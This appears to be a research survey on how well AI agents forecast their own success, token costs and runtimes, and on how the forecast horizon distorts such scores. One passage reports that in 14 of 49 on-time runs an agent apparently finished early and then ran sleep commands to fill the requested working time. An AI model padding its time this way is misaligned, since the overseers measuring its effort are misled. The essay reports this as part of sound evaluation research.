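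Xie mainly tested whether self-monitoring helps the agent survive. Across 20 random starting points, three self-monitoring modules, including the one that forecasts hidden states, brought no significant benefit when the agent was free to ignore them. Their outputs hardly varied, and changing them had almost no effect on the agent's choices. In an environment that kept changing, feeding the modules' outputs directly into decisions raised food eaten per death from 0.90 to 1.08 ($p = 0.06$), but an agent without self-monitoring reached 1.03, and a slightly larger network without the modules reached 1.18. The self-prediction error still fell during training, so a falling error is poor evidence that an agent has learned something useful about itself.

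A short horizon can make a language model look better at predicting itself than it is. Suppose an engineer asks her agent after every tool call whether it will work on the same file at the next step. If it stays with the same file 90% of the time, always predicting "yes" is right 90% of the time. An agent that is right 92% of the time makes only a fifth fewer mistakes than that baseline. Scoring only the steps at which the agent changes files wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent that always predicted a change would then get full marks.

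### Small errors that grow

When the horizon is too long, skill against the base rate disappears. In *Forecast skill horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) use the title term for the lead time at which a probability forecast stops beating the climatological distribution. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) applies the same idea to ecosystems, defining the relative forecast limit as the first time skill over the reference reaches zero. In the model with one timescale, skill against the base rate fades gradually without reaching zero, falling below 5% at 1.5 times the timescale.

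In a chaotic system, accuracy can decline much more suddenly. *Predictability*, a physics review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, gives much the same formula as Ganguly for how long a forecast stays useful: $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(\text{tolerance}/\text{initial error})$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the error grows. Suppose the initial error is 1% of the quantity's standard deviation, $\lambda$ is 0.2 per step, and the tester can tolerate an error of half a standard deviation. The horizon is then $5\ln 50$, or about 20 steps.

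Ten steps ahead, this forecaster's error is 7% of a standard deviation, and the forecast removes more than 99% of the squared error of the base-rate baseline. At 20 steps it removes 70%, and at 23 steps it removes none. Two testers who chose horizons of 10 and 25 steps would reach opposite conclusions about the same forecaster. Boffetta and colleagues assume that an outside observer makes the forecast, and they say in a footnote that they do so to avoid the problem of self-prediction. An agent that reads its own forecast could change the path the formula describes.

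The formula may be a poor guide to generated text. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) expects an early error to grow exponentially over the following tokens if the growth rate is positive, but lists measuring that rate as an open problem. Jaca and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical runs and found that exponential curves generally fit them poorly, because about 90% of the pairs separated suddenly once their tokens differed. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern inside a single pass through Llama 3.1 8B. Most tiny changes to the input left the model's final internal state unchanged, but a few caused sudden jumps.

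A forecast of exact text can therefore be perfect for hundreds of tokens and almost worthless soon after. An average over many runs would hide this, because it mixes runs that have split with runs that haven't. The size of the model's context window also affects when runs split. With some medium-sized windows, Jaca and colleagues' runs never split, because the altered prompt left the window before it could change a token.

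### Chances that compound

A long horizon can hide an agent's skill at predicting itself even if small differences don't grow. Suppose an agent believes it gets each step right with a probability of 0.99, but the true probability is 0.985. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the job, the agent will put its chance of finishing 100 steps at $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, when the true chance is 22%. An error of half a percentage point per step becomes an error of about 15 points for the whole job.

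Now suppose that every job has 100 steps, with the same 1% risk of failure at each. A forecaster that understands the agent perfectly will give every job a 37% chance of success. The past success rate alone would give the same forecast, so the forecaster gets a skill score of zero despite its perfect understanding. This happens because no information available at the start separates the jobs that will succeed from those that will fail.

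Mixing short and long jobs creates the opposite illusion. Suppose half of the jobs have 10 steps and a 90% chance of success, and the other half have 100 steps. A forecaster who knows only the chance of success for each length will have 31% less error than one who always predicts the overall base rate. This improvement comes entirely from knowing how long each job is, so a separate base rate for each length would match it.

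Even a forecaster that knows the true probability of success will have an expected error that changes with the horizon. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the chance that every step succeeds falls to 50% after 69 steps, where the expected Brier score is at its worst, 0.25. After 300 steps, the chance is 5% and the score improves to about 0.05, because failure is almost certain and therefore easy to predict.

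Researchers disagree about whether real agents fail at a constant rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time would explain METR's early results. Each agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon, and its horizon for 80% success would be about a third as long. Kwa and colleagues had measured a quarter to a sixth. Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve,

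$$S(t) = \exp\left[-(t/s)^{\kappa}\right],$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $s$ sets the scale, and the risk falls with time if $\kappa$ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and reports that Ord has since given up the constant rate. A value of 0.7 would make the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, which agrees with the measurements.

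*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues, however, that such curves can't show how risk changes during a task, because they combine tasks that differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure at each step and the other half 3%. The average risk is 1.55% at the first step. After 100 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, and the average risk among the survivors is only 0.24%, although the risk within each task never changed. A forecaster who assumed a constant 1.55% risk would predict that 21% of the tasks survive 100 steps, but 48% do. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish a change in risk within tasks from a change in the mix of surviving tasks.

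Other evidence suggests that the risk of error rises during a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from a first error. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which compared ten models over 23,392 runs, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If it had the same, independent chance of completing each quarter of a task about four times as long, it would complete $0.758^4$, or about 33%, of those longer tasks. It completed only 22%.

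The results for the ten models together are less clear. Their average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% that compounding the average would predict. Part of that gap arises because the weakest models pull down the average before it is compounded, which lowers the prediction for the whole group. Success was also slightly higher on very long tasks, at 52.1%, than on long ones. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that failed before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The paper interprets such increases as a sign that errors at different steps are linked, but the longer tasks may also have been harder from the beginning.

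*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the idea that errors compound independently from step to step as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. It describes runs as either going well or derailing badly, with no reliable way yet to predict which will derail. An engineer who needs a base rate for 100-step jobs should therefore measure it on 100-step jobs, because an estimate calculated from shorter jobs could be too high or too low.

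### Forecasting a rate or a total

When the details can't be predicted, the tester can ask for a coarser prediction. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but records give a good idea of how many rainy days the month will have. Climate forecasts cover such statistics over many years and don't require predicting the sequence of daily weather.

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the engineer's agent writes 400 tokens per step on average, with a standard deviation of 300 and a timescale of 20 steps. A forecast for the single step 500 steps from now will typically be wrong by about 300 tokens. A forecast of the total over the next 1,000 steps is more accurate. Because nearby steps are correlated, the 1,000 counts contain about as much information as 25 independent ones, so their average has a standard deviation of about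 60, and a forecast of 400,000 tokens in total will usually be within about 15%. If the counts were independent, the uncertainty would be about 2%.

Her question about test files can also become coarser. Suppose each job has 100 steps, and at each step the agent has a 0.5% chance of editing the test files if it hasn't already done so.

| Target | Best forecast | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A first edit at step 60 | 0.4% | Almost never, so "no" is nearly always right |
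| An edit at some point in the job | 39% | Varies from job to job |
| The number of jobs with an edit, out of the next 100 | 39 | Usually between 34 and 44 |

The engineer learns more about how the agent behaves from the third target, and a good forecaster can predict it closely, but so can a base-rate baseline. A small error in forecasting the total is therefore weak evidence of skill unless totals differ between groups of jobs. She could ask for separate forecasts for jobs with and without tight deadlines, and see whether the agent predicts the difference. Averaging also doesn't remove a consistent mistake. If the agent underestimates its tokens per step by 5%, its forecast of the total will be 5% too low however long the job is.

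In weather forecasting, coarser targets often have longer timescales as well. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth*, a page in its user guide, explains that larger weather systems usually last longer and are easier to predict. Forecasts are good to about two days ahead for small fronts, about four for cyclones, and about eight for the largest atmospheric waves. In October 2022, a forecast six and a half days ahead showed gales over southern and northwestern France, but forecasts issued half a day and a day later showed a weaker storm. The guide says that only a general forecast of windy, unsettled weather would have been justified at that range.

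*Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (Patel, Arcomano and colleagues, 2024) shows that one model's useful horizon can vary widely with what it predicts. The model predicted departures from normal rainfall near the equator up to 15 days ahead in the eastern Pacific and 11.5 days ahead in the western Pacific. It predicted the El Niño cycle three to seven months ahead, depending on the season. That horizon is longer because the ocean changes much more slowly than the air.

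The results of Jaca and colleagues suggest that something similar holds for language models. When they compared the meaning of whole sentences instead of the internal state at each token, pairs of runs separated more gradually. A tester could therefore ask a model to predict the conclusion of a long answer from a distance at which it could not predict the wording. But the coarser question must still cover what the tester needs to know. If she needs to know which file the agent will change, a good forecast of how many files it will change is not enough.

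### When later states are easier to predict

Accuracy doesn't always fall as the horizon grows. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) used simple simulated physics to train four kinds of world model, which are programs that predict how their surroundings will change. Each model received the true state for 10 steps and then predicted the next 90 without further observations. The errors of one model, MoSim, grew exponentially, probably because it works out each state only from the one before. But on a task with a spinning top, errors fell at longer horizons, likely because friction brings the top to rest and an object at rest is easy to predict.

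Text can also settle into a loop, in which a language model repeats the same phrase and the next hundred tokens become easy to forecast. Farid shows how the chance of leaving the loop depends on the temperature. If the repeated token's score is 5 points above that of the only other plausible token, the chance is about 0.7% per token at a temperature of 1, and 0.005% at 0.5. Over 100 tokens, the loop continues about half the time at the higher temperature and more than 99% of the time at the lower one. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of models, the gap between the scores grew as the loop continued and then levelled off, so the loop became harder, but not impossible, to leave.

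A coding job can follow the same pattern. An agent often breaks a program while rebuilding it and then repairs it, so the engineer may find it harder to predict whether the program will run at step 40 than whether it will run at the end. If 95% of jobs end with a working program, always forecasting 95% gives an expected Brier score below 0.05. The agent's forecast for the end of the job could therefore look far more accurate than its forecast for step 40, even if it added less information beyond the base rate.

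## Agents' forecasts of their own success, cost and runtime

When the engineer asks her agent whether it will finish a task, how many tokens it will use and how long it will take, the forecast horizon is the whole task. Agents tend to predict success too often, and they usually predict that they will use fewer tokens and take more time than they actually do.

### Success before the work begins

Barkan and colleagues started with 1,140 short Python tasks that a model completes in a single answer. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each task, and collected the solutions separately. They turned reasoning off to prevent self-simulation. Every model forecast a higher success rate than it achieved. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

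An overconfident model may still give lower forecasts to tasks that are harder for it. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Adding 20 points to every forecast wouldn't change the AUROC, so it measures ranking separately from overconfidence. Most of the models scored above 0.5.

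In a second experiment, each model was offered nine work contracts in a row, each for one coding task. It could decline a contract, or accept it and gain a dollar for success or lose a dollar for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. The expected profit was therefore zero whether the model accepted every contract or declined them all, while a perfect predictor would earn 50 cents per contract on average. The model could see earlier contracts and their results, so it could learn from them.

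Over 512 such sequences, GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as at the start and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. It had stopped accepting contracts that it already rated as less promising, but it had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, since its AUROC did not improve. A model that accepts 65% of solvable contracts and 35% of unsolvable ones earns $0.5 \times 0.65 - 0.5 \times 0.35$, or 15 cents per contract, while a model with the same ranking that accepts every contract earns nothing.

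Every model's forecasts still averaged more than 50% after repeated feedback that it had failed. The models' decisions were roughly rational given those forecasts, and poor results came mainly from the forecasts. Nearly all the models received the same sequences, so a sense of which tasks are hard for language models in general could have been enough to choose well.

Kaddour and colleagues used longer jobs, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. A separate copy of the model forecast the outcome after reading the project, without being able to run or change anything. Gemini 3 Pro forecast a 99% chance of success on average and solved 22% of the tasks. Always forecasting 99% at that success rate would give an average Brier score of 0.76, compared with 0.17 for always forecasting 22%.

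The AUROC of these early forecasts was 0.53 for Gemini, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only 100 tasks, the confidence intervals for GPT and Claude extended down to about 0.5. The forecasts contained little that was specific to one model, since all three fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

The engineer can correct forecasts that are consistently too high if she has a record of past jobs. When GPT-5.2-Codex judged finished patches, its calibration error, the average gap between the forecast probability and the actual success rate, was 0.42. A standard statistical correction reduced it to 0.01, but forecasting the overall success rate for every job would also give a calibration error near zero. The correction shifts the forecasts without changing their order, so she would still have little idea which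 jobs will fail.

### Token costs

Bai and colleagues asked eight models to forecast their token use on 500 coding problems, with three forecasts per problem. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. The highest for input tokens was 0.38, for Kimi K2. Even after the best linear correction, forecasts with a correlation of 0.39 account for only about 15% of the variance in actual use.

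Part of the shortfall comes from variation between runs of the same problem. Bai and colleagues averaged token use over four runs, which halves the random error, so this variation probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Human experts had sorted the problems into broad groups by how long a developer would need to solve them. Their ratings had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.32 with token use. Kendall's tau usually gives a lower number for the same relationship than the measure used for the agents' forecasts, so a person's rough rating may predict token use about as well as the agent's own inspection of the code.

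All eight models forecast too few tokens, especially input tokens. The prompt contained a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have pulled the forecasts towards that figure. Removing the example made the underestimates worse and reduced the correlations to between 0.12 and 0.21 for the two models that still followed the instructions.

Forecasting can also cost more than it saves. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to forecast a task as to do it. Sonnet 4.5's forecasts cost about a third as much as the task, and GPT-5.2's cost less than 6% as much.

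Input tokens are hard to forecast because the agent reads its history again at every call. If the first call has an input of $L$ tokens and each call adds $g$ tokens to the history, the total input over $n$ calls is

$$nL + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

With $L = 10{,}000$, $g = 2{,}000$ and 50 calls, the total is 2.95 million tokens. An agent that expects 30 calls would forecast 1.17 million, underestimating the number of calls by 40% and the tokens by 60%.

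Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built this effect into an outside predictor, a set of decision-tree models trained on records of past runs. It describes a stretch of a run by the number of calls $n$, the growth of the history $g$, and a remainder $b$, which is what the stretch uses beyond $n$ times its starting input. If stretch $B$ follows stretch $A$, which started with an input of $L_A$ tokens, their total cost is

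$$(n_A+n_B)L_A + b_A + b_B + n_B g_A.$$

The last term is the cost of rereading what $A$ added. For example, reading a 5,000-token file with 20 calls left adds 100,000 input tokens over those calls.

Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs of six models on 240 tasks and tested forecasts at four points. They compared their predictor with several alternatives, including the agent's own forecasts. The table gives average errors in tokens for GPT-5.4 on coding tasks.

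| Time of forecast | Target | Agent's own error | Outside predictor's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Whole task | 152,000 | 144,000 |
| Before a call, with its prompt ready | That call | 70.9 | 64.5 |
| During the call's output | That call | 80.2 | 38.9 |
| After a call | Rest of the task | 126,000 | 80,000 |

Errors for a single call are very small because the length of the prompt is already known. For the whole task, always forecasting the median of past runs gave an average error of 179,000 tokens. The agent's own forecast reduced that error by 15% and the outside predictor's by 20%, so the agent had little or no advantage from its knowledge of itself.

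However, the outside predictor needs records of similar tasks. On new kinds of task, its errors were 31% larger than the agent's for a single call and 47% larger for the rest of the task. After training on 20 tasks of the new kind, its errors were 18% and 15% smaller than the agent's, respectively. An engineer with no records of similar tasks may therefore do better to ask the agent at first, then switch to an outside predictor once she has a few dozen records.

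Asking an agent for a range shows how uncertain it thinks its forecast is. Models had to give a range that would contain the total 90% of the time, but the ranges they gave before starting the task contained it in only 53% of runs. The outside predictor's ranges contained it in 82% of runs, helped by a correction fitted on separate tasks.

### Runtimes

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* asked four models how many seconds they would take on 68 tasks, most of which took under 90 seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models tended to underestimate, with median forecasts of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their forecasts did not correlate significantly with the actual times. On six longer tasks with tools, forecasts were off by factors of 5 to 10.

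The paper also tested whether models could pick the slower of two tasks. They did so almost perfectly on random pairs, where simple rules such as "code takes longer than a summary" often work. On 26 pairs chosen to defeat such rules, accuracy was between 46% and 58%. In 11 of these pairs, the task labelled harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 chose correctly on only two of them. This suggests that it was judging by difficulty, but because the pairs were chosen to mislead, the result is weak evidence of how it would do on ordinary pairs. Five other pairs differed by less than 5% in runtime, so no predictor could order them reliably if repeated runs vary by more than that.

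Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested much longer work in their AgentTime benchmark, which has 222 tasks drawn from 18 benchmarks. The tasks range from exam questions to training a model. They gave each agent the task description and asked it to forecast how many minutes the task would take, then ran the task in a separate session with no time limit. The agents were Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

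Fable, Astra and Sol all had a median runtime forecast of 15 minutes, but their median runtimes were 13, 10 and 6 minutes, respectively. Fable overestimated its runtime on 63% of tasks, Astra on 66% and Sol on 83%. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol.

### Scoring tasks that last minutes or days

AgentTime reports ratios because differences in minutes would give the longest tasks almost all the weight. A forecast of 3 minutes for a 1-minute task is off by 2 minutes, and a forecast of 12 hours for a 10-hour task is off by 120. In an average of differences, the second counts 60 times as much, although it is far more accurate as a proportion. For forecasts $F_i$ and runtimes $T_i$, the benchmark's typical factor is

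$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|\ln\frac{F_i}{T_i}\right|\right).$$

Forecasts of twice and half the actual runtime both count as off by a factor of 2. The two forecasts above are off by factors of 3 and 1.2, and their typical factor is 1.9.

Token counts have the same problem. TokenCast's forecasts made before the task were off by an average of 32,200 tokens on a test with very long documents, or 4% of average use, and by 8,000 tokens on exam questions, or 16%. Someone paying the bill also needs the absolute error, because a tenfold error on a ten-second task costs almost nothing. Ratios also don't work for a forecast of zero, which Fable gave twice, so the tester should decide in advance how to treat one.

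A typical factor combines consistent bias with scatter. On average, Sol's forecasts were about 3 times the runtime, Astra's 1.4 times and Fable's 1.3 times. If the logarithms of the errors are roughly normally distributed, dividing all of Sol's forecasts by 3 would reduce its typical factor from 3.8 to about 2.6. Correcting the other two in the same way would leave Astra at about 2.8 and Fable at about 2.5. Correcting for Sol's usual overestimate would therefore remove most of its apparent disadvantage.

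To find out whether forecasts rise with runtime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

$$\ln F = \alpha + \beta \ln T.$$

If the slope $\beta$ is 1, the forecast doubles when the runtime doubles. An agent that always forecasts three times its runtime also has a slope of 1, so the slope doesn't measure bias. The slope was 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. Only Fable's 95% confidence interval excluded 1, and it did so narrowly.

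A slope below 1 can also arise without any fault in the forecaster. If it has limited information and always gives its best estimate of $\ln T$, the expected slope equals the share of the variance in $\ln T$ that it can explain, which is below 1. The tester can check for this by refitting the line with $\ln T$ as the outcome, which gives such a forecaster an expected slope of 1.

These slopes come from all 18 benchmarks together, so they could reflect little more than the agents knowing that exam questions are quick and training a model is slow. An earlier study by the same researchers used only tasks of rebuilding a program from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about an hour and a half for most of them, with slopes of 0.24 and 0.19. Opus happened to run for 85 minutes on average, so it looked well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts looked four times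 too long. The earlier study used older models and collected their forecasts at the start of the working session, so the comparison isn't exact. Comparing an agent's forecasts with a base rate for each benchmark would show how much they add within one kind of task.

### One run per task, and runs that stop early

AgentTime compares each forecast with one run, which may have been unusually fast or slow. To estimate how much this matters, suppose runtimes vary between repeated runs as much as token use did in the study by Bai and colleagues, where the highest token count in four runs was typically twice the lowest. If the logarithm of runtime is normally distributed, its standard deviation would be about $\ln 2/2.06 = 0.34$, because the expected range of four normal draws is 2.06 standard deviations. A forecaster that predicted every task's typical runtime exactly would still typically be off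 by a factor of about 1.3 on a single run.

This noise is small compared with Fable's factor of 2.6, which would fall only to about 2.5 without it. It affects the slope more, because noise in $\ln T$ flattens the fitted line. If the measured logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.5 across tasks, noise of 0.34 multiplies the slope by $1 - 0.34^2/1.5^2$, or 0.95. If the tasks are more alike and the standard deviation is 0.6, the same noise multiplies the slope by 0.68. Repeated runs are therefore more important when a tester uses one kind of task than when the tester mixes many kinds.

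Time limits also make runtime forecasts harder to score, because some runs are stopped before they finish. Suppose an agent forecasts 40 minutes for a task that would take 120, and the tester stops it after 30. Recording the runtime as 30 minutes makes the forecast look a third too high, when the task would have taken three times as long as forecast. Dropping such runs also biases the score, because it removes the longest tasks, where forecasts are most likely to be too low.

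A run stopped at the time limit $c$ reveals only that its runtime would have exceeded $c$. A tester can include this in the score if the forecast is a full probability distribution. If the forecast gives a density $f(t)$ for each possible runtime $t$ and a probability $S(c)$ of running longer than $c$, a run that finishes at time $t$ scores $-\ln f(t)$ and a stopped run scores $-\ln S(c)$, with lower scores being better. If the forecast is a single number, the tester can at least report stopped runs separately and check whether the forecast was above $c$.

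AgentTime set no time limit on the runs it compared with forecasts. In a separate experiment on requested working times, 41 runs reached a hidden limit. The researchers kept these runs in the results but recorded that the agent had not stopped voluntarily. Sometimes the limit is part of what is being forecast, as with Barkan's agents, which had 70 tool calls to finish a coding task. The forecast question should then state the limit, since an agent that fails with 70 calls might succeed with 100.

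### Forecasting a runtime and keeping to a requested one

In the experiment on requested working times, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents how long to work on each task. Each agent received each task three times, with requested times that typically increased by a factor of four, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest requested time was 60 hours.

| Agent | Typical factor off, forecast | Typical factor off, requested time | Slope, all tasks pooled | Slope within tasks |
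|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Astra was much better at keeping to a requested time than at forecasting how long it would take. An agent with a clock can keep to a requested time by checking the clock and adjusting when it stops, but it can't adjust a forecast it has already given. If it gives the forecast and does the work in the same conversation, it could make the forecast come true by waiting.

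The slopes in the table show how runtime responds to the requested runtime, and pooling the tasks makes this response look stronger than it is. For example, an agent that ignores requests might always take 5 minutes on an easy task and 80 minutes on a hard one. If the tester requests 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes on the easy task and 20, 80 and 320 minutes on the hard one, the slope within each task is zero. But a single line fitted to the logarithms of the requested and actual runtimes for all six runs has a slope of 0.6, because the hard task has both longer requests and longer runtimes.

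Fable's pooled slope of 0.59 is mostly an effect of this kind. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times longer, Sol 5 times and Astra 12 times. Fable did respond to the requested time on open-ended work, such as improving an algorithm, where its slope within tasks was 0.77. On the other benchmarks the slope was 0.16, so Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed.

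Agents that finished on time didn't always work until the end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the logs of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks with tools. In 11, the agent was still changing the result or running a necessary job in the last fifth of the time. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then ran a sleep command. On about two-thirds of tasks, an agent's longest run scored the same as its shortest. A tester who measures only the time therefore can't tell whether an agent worked through an extra hour or waited.

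### Too few tokens and too many minutes

Agents underestimate tokens but overestimate minutes, even though writing more tokens takes more time. One explanation is that they expect too few steps but think each step takes much longer than it does. Suppose an agent writes 48,000 tokens at 80 tokens per second and finishes in 10 minutes. If it had forecast 24,000 tokens and 15 minutes, the implied speed would be about 27 tokens per second, a third of the real one.

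Models may base estimates of their own speed on human speed, since their training data contain many human accounts of how long work takes and few measurements of how fast models work. An experiment with two models partly supports this. Claude Fable 5 forecast that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast about three times as long, so neither was simply reporting human times. But they may have started from a human time and shortened it too little.

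Rereading adds to the difference. If every call takes equally long, an agent that expects 30 calls but makes 50 will underestimate its time by 40%. In the earlier example, the same error led it to underestimate its input tokens by 60%. Rereading can't be the whole explanation, because Bai and colleagues found that agents also underestimated output tokens. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted only the new tokens at each turn and still found that agents usually forecast too few.

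The studies also used different models and tasks. Bai and colleagues tested models released up to early 2026, all on repairing software, while AgentTime covers newer agents and many kinds of work. Agents also don't always overestimate runtimes, as the two small open models show. A tester could separate these explanations by asking one agent to predict the calls, tokens and minutes for the same job, then comparing all three predictions with the log. If the agent predicted too few calls but too many minutes, it probably overestimated the runtime because it misjudged its own speed.

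### Forecasts as the end of the task approaches

Agents' forecasts of their own success often don't improve as they work, even though they have less left to forecast and more evidence to use. Barkan and colleagues ran ten models on 499 coding tasks and asked for the chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly to a similar level on tasks they went on to fail. Reasoning models did no better than models without reasoning.

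Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in confidence. They showed a copy of the model the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a run and asked it to estimate the run's chance of success. Another copy saw only the finished patch and the project. The table gives the average forecasts in percent.

| Model | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% | Finished patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 35 |
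| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 27 |

As the forecasts fell, they came closer to the actual success rate for GPT and Gemini, but they fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones. Claude's AUROC declined from 0.62 to 0.52, GPT's stayed near 0.53, and only Gemini's improved, from 0.49 to 0.64. An agent's average forecast can therefore become more accurate without its forecasts getting any better at distinguishing runs that will succeed from runs that will fail.

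The two studies may have found different trends because they asked different observers different questions. Barkan's agents judged their own progress while they worked. In Kaddour's study, separate copies read part of a run and were prompted to look for signs of confusion, which could have made them more doubtful. Their confidence rose again when they saw the patch without the struggle that produced it. Telling the reviewing copies to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. The tasks and models also differed, so neither trend can be assumed to hold for a new agent.

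Nobody can locate the points at 25%, 50% and 75% of a run until it has ended. An engineer watching a live run can ask for a forecast after the twentieth call, but not after the first quarter. If the question mentions the percentage, the predictor can also infer how much work is left.

In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues recorded complete runs of five models on box-pushing puzzles, questions that require searching, coding tasks and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run, pausing after every turn except the last. At each pause, the model gave a range for the tokens or other resources still needed, or said that the task could no longer be completed within the budget. The range contained the true amount in at most half of cases, and in far fewer for some models. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and task type.

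Getting further into a task didn't reliably improve the models' judgments of whether it could still succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments on the puzzles scored 22 points higher over all turns than at the first turn alone, but Qwen3 235B's judgments on coding tasks scored 12.5 points lower. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they usually predicted failure only in the last fifth of the budget.

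Even late warnings can reduce wasted tokens. Stopping a run as soon as the model labeled the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

In the warehouse simulation, Lin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a simple baseline, which assumes that an agent keeps using a resource at its average rate so far. If the agent has used $C_k$ after $k$ of $N$ turns, the baseline predicts that it will use another $(C_k/k)N - C_k$. The models beat this baseline in most cases when forecasting the use of warehouse space, but often not when forecasting money. The baseline suits the warehouse because the number of turns is fixed at 12. On a coding job, the engineer would also have to forecast how many turns remain.

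A tester can easily mistake a shorter horizon for better forecasting. Suppose a job has used 900,000 tokens and needs another 100,000. If an agent forecasts 200,000 more, its forecast of the remainder is double the true amount, but its forecast of the total is only 10% too high. The tester should therefore score the forecast of the remainder and compare it with a baseline forecast made from the same log. Long runs also provide many more points at which to ask for a forecast, and points within a run are closely related. Ouyang and colleagues give each task equal weight for this reason, and Lin and colleagues limit how many points they sample from long coding runs.

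TokenCast shows the effect of new evidence more clearly, because the agent and the outside predictor forecast the same amount at the same time. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4's error was 6% larger than the predictor's before the task. When both forecast the rest of the task after a call, it was 58% larger. The agent's error fell in absolute terms, partly because less was left to forecast, but the predictor made much better use of the log.

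Once a task is over, the horizon is zero and the agent only has to estimate what already happened. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long they had taken on 23 finished tasks. With the full log in view, Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, Sol's error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from exam questions, and without those questions the factors were between 1.4 and 2.0. In an earlier study, agents' estimates after the run had a correlation of 0.86 with actual runtime in Claude Code and 0.48 in Codex. The number of events in the log correlated slightly better with runtime, at 0.91 and 0.52.

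## Checking a test against the system's timescales

A tester can find out how far a score depends on the choice of horizon by running six checks:

1. Score the same target at several distances. Plot the forecast's error beside the errors of persistence and the base rate, and beside the lowest error that noise allows.
2. Find the range of horizons in which a perfect predictor would clearly beat both baselines. Scores outside it say little.
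3. Divide each horizon by the measured timescale before comparing systems.
4. Count the independent observations, and use whole runs or long blocks to estimate uncertainty.
5. Score the forecasts again with surrogate data, which keep the autocorrelation but break the link between forecast and outcome.
6. Repeat the test after a change of model, harness or serving speed.

Three studies from late 2026 apply some of these checks to learned world models. These models forecast their surroundings or recordings of people's brains, not their own behaviour, so the studies are useful for their methods but are not evidence of self-knowledge.

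### Sweeping the horizon

The prediction distances should grow by a roughly constant factor, for example 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 steps, because forecasts 90 and 100 steps ahead are nearly the same test. The tester should use the same starting points at every distance. Otherwise the longer distances would include only the longer runs, since a run with 25 steps left allows a forecast 10 steps ahead but not 30.

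The tester has to estimate the best possible score separately at each horizon. They save the agent's state, let several copies continue from it, and measure how much the copies' outcomes vary. The average variance among the copies is the lowest expected mean squared error for any forecast made at that point.

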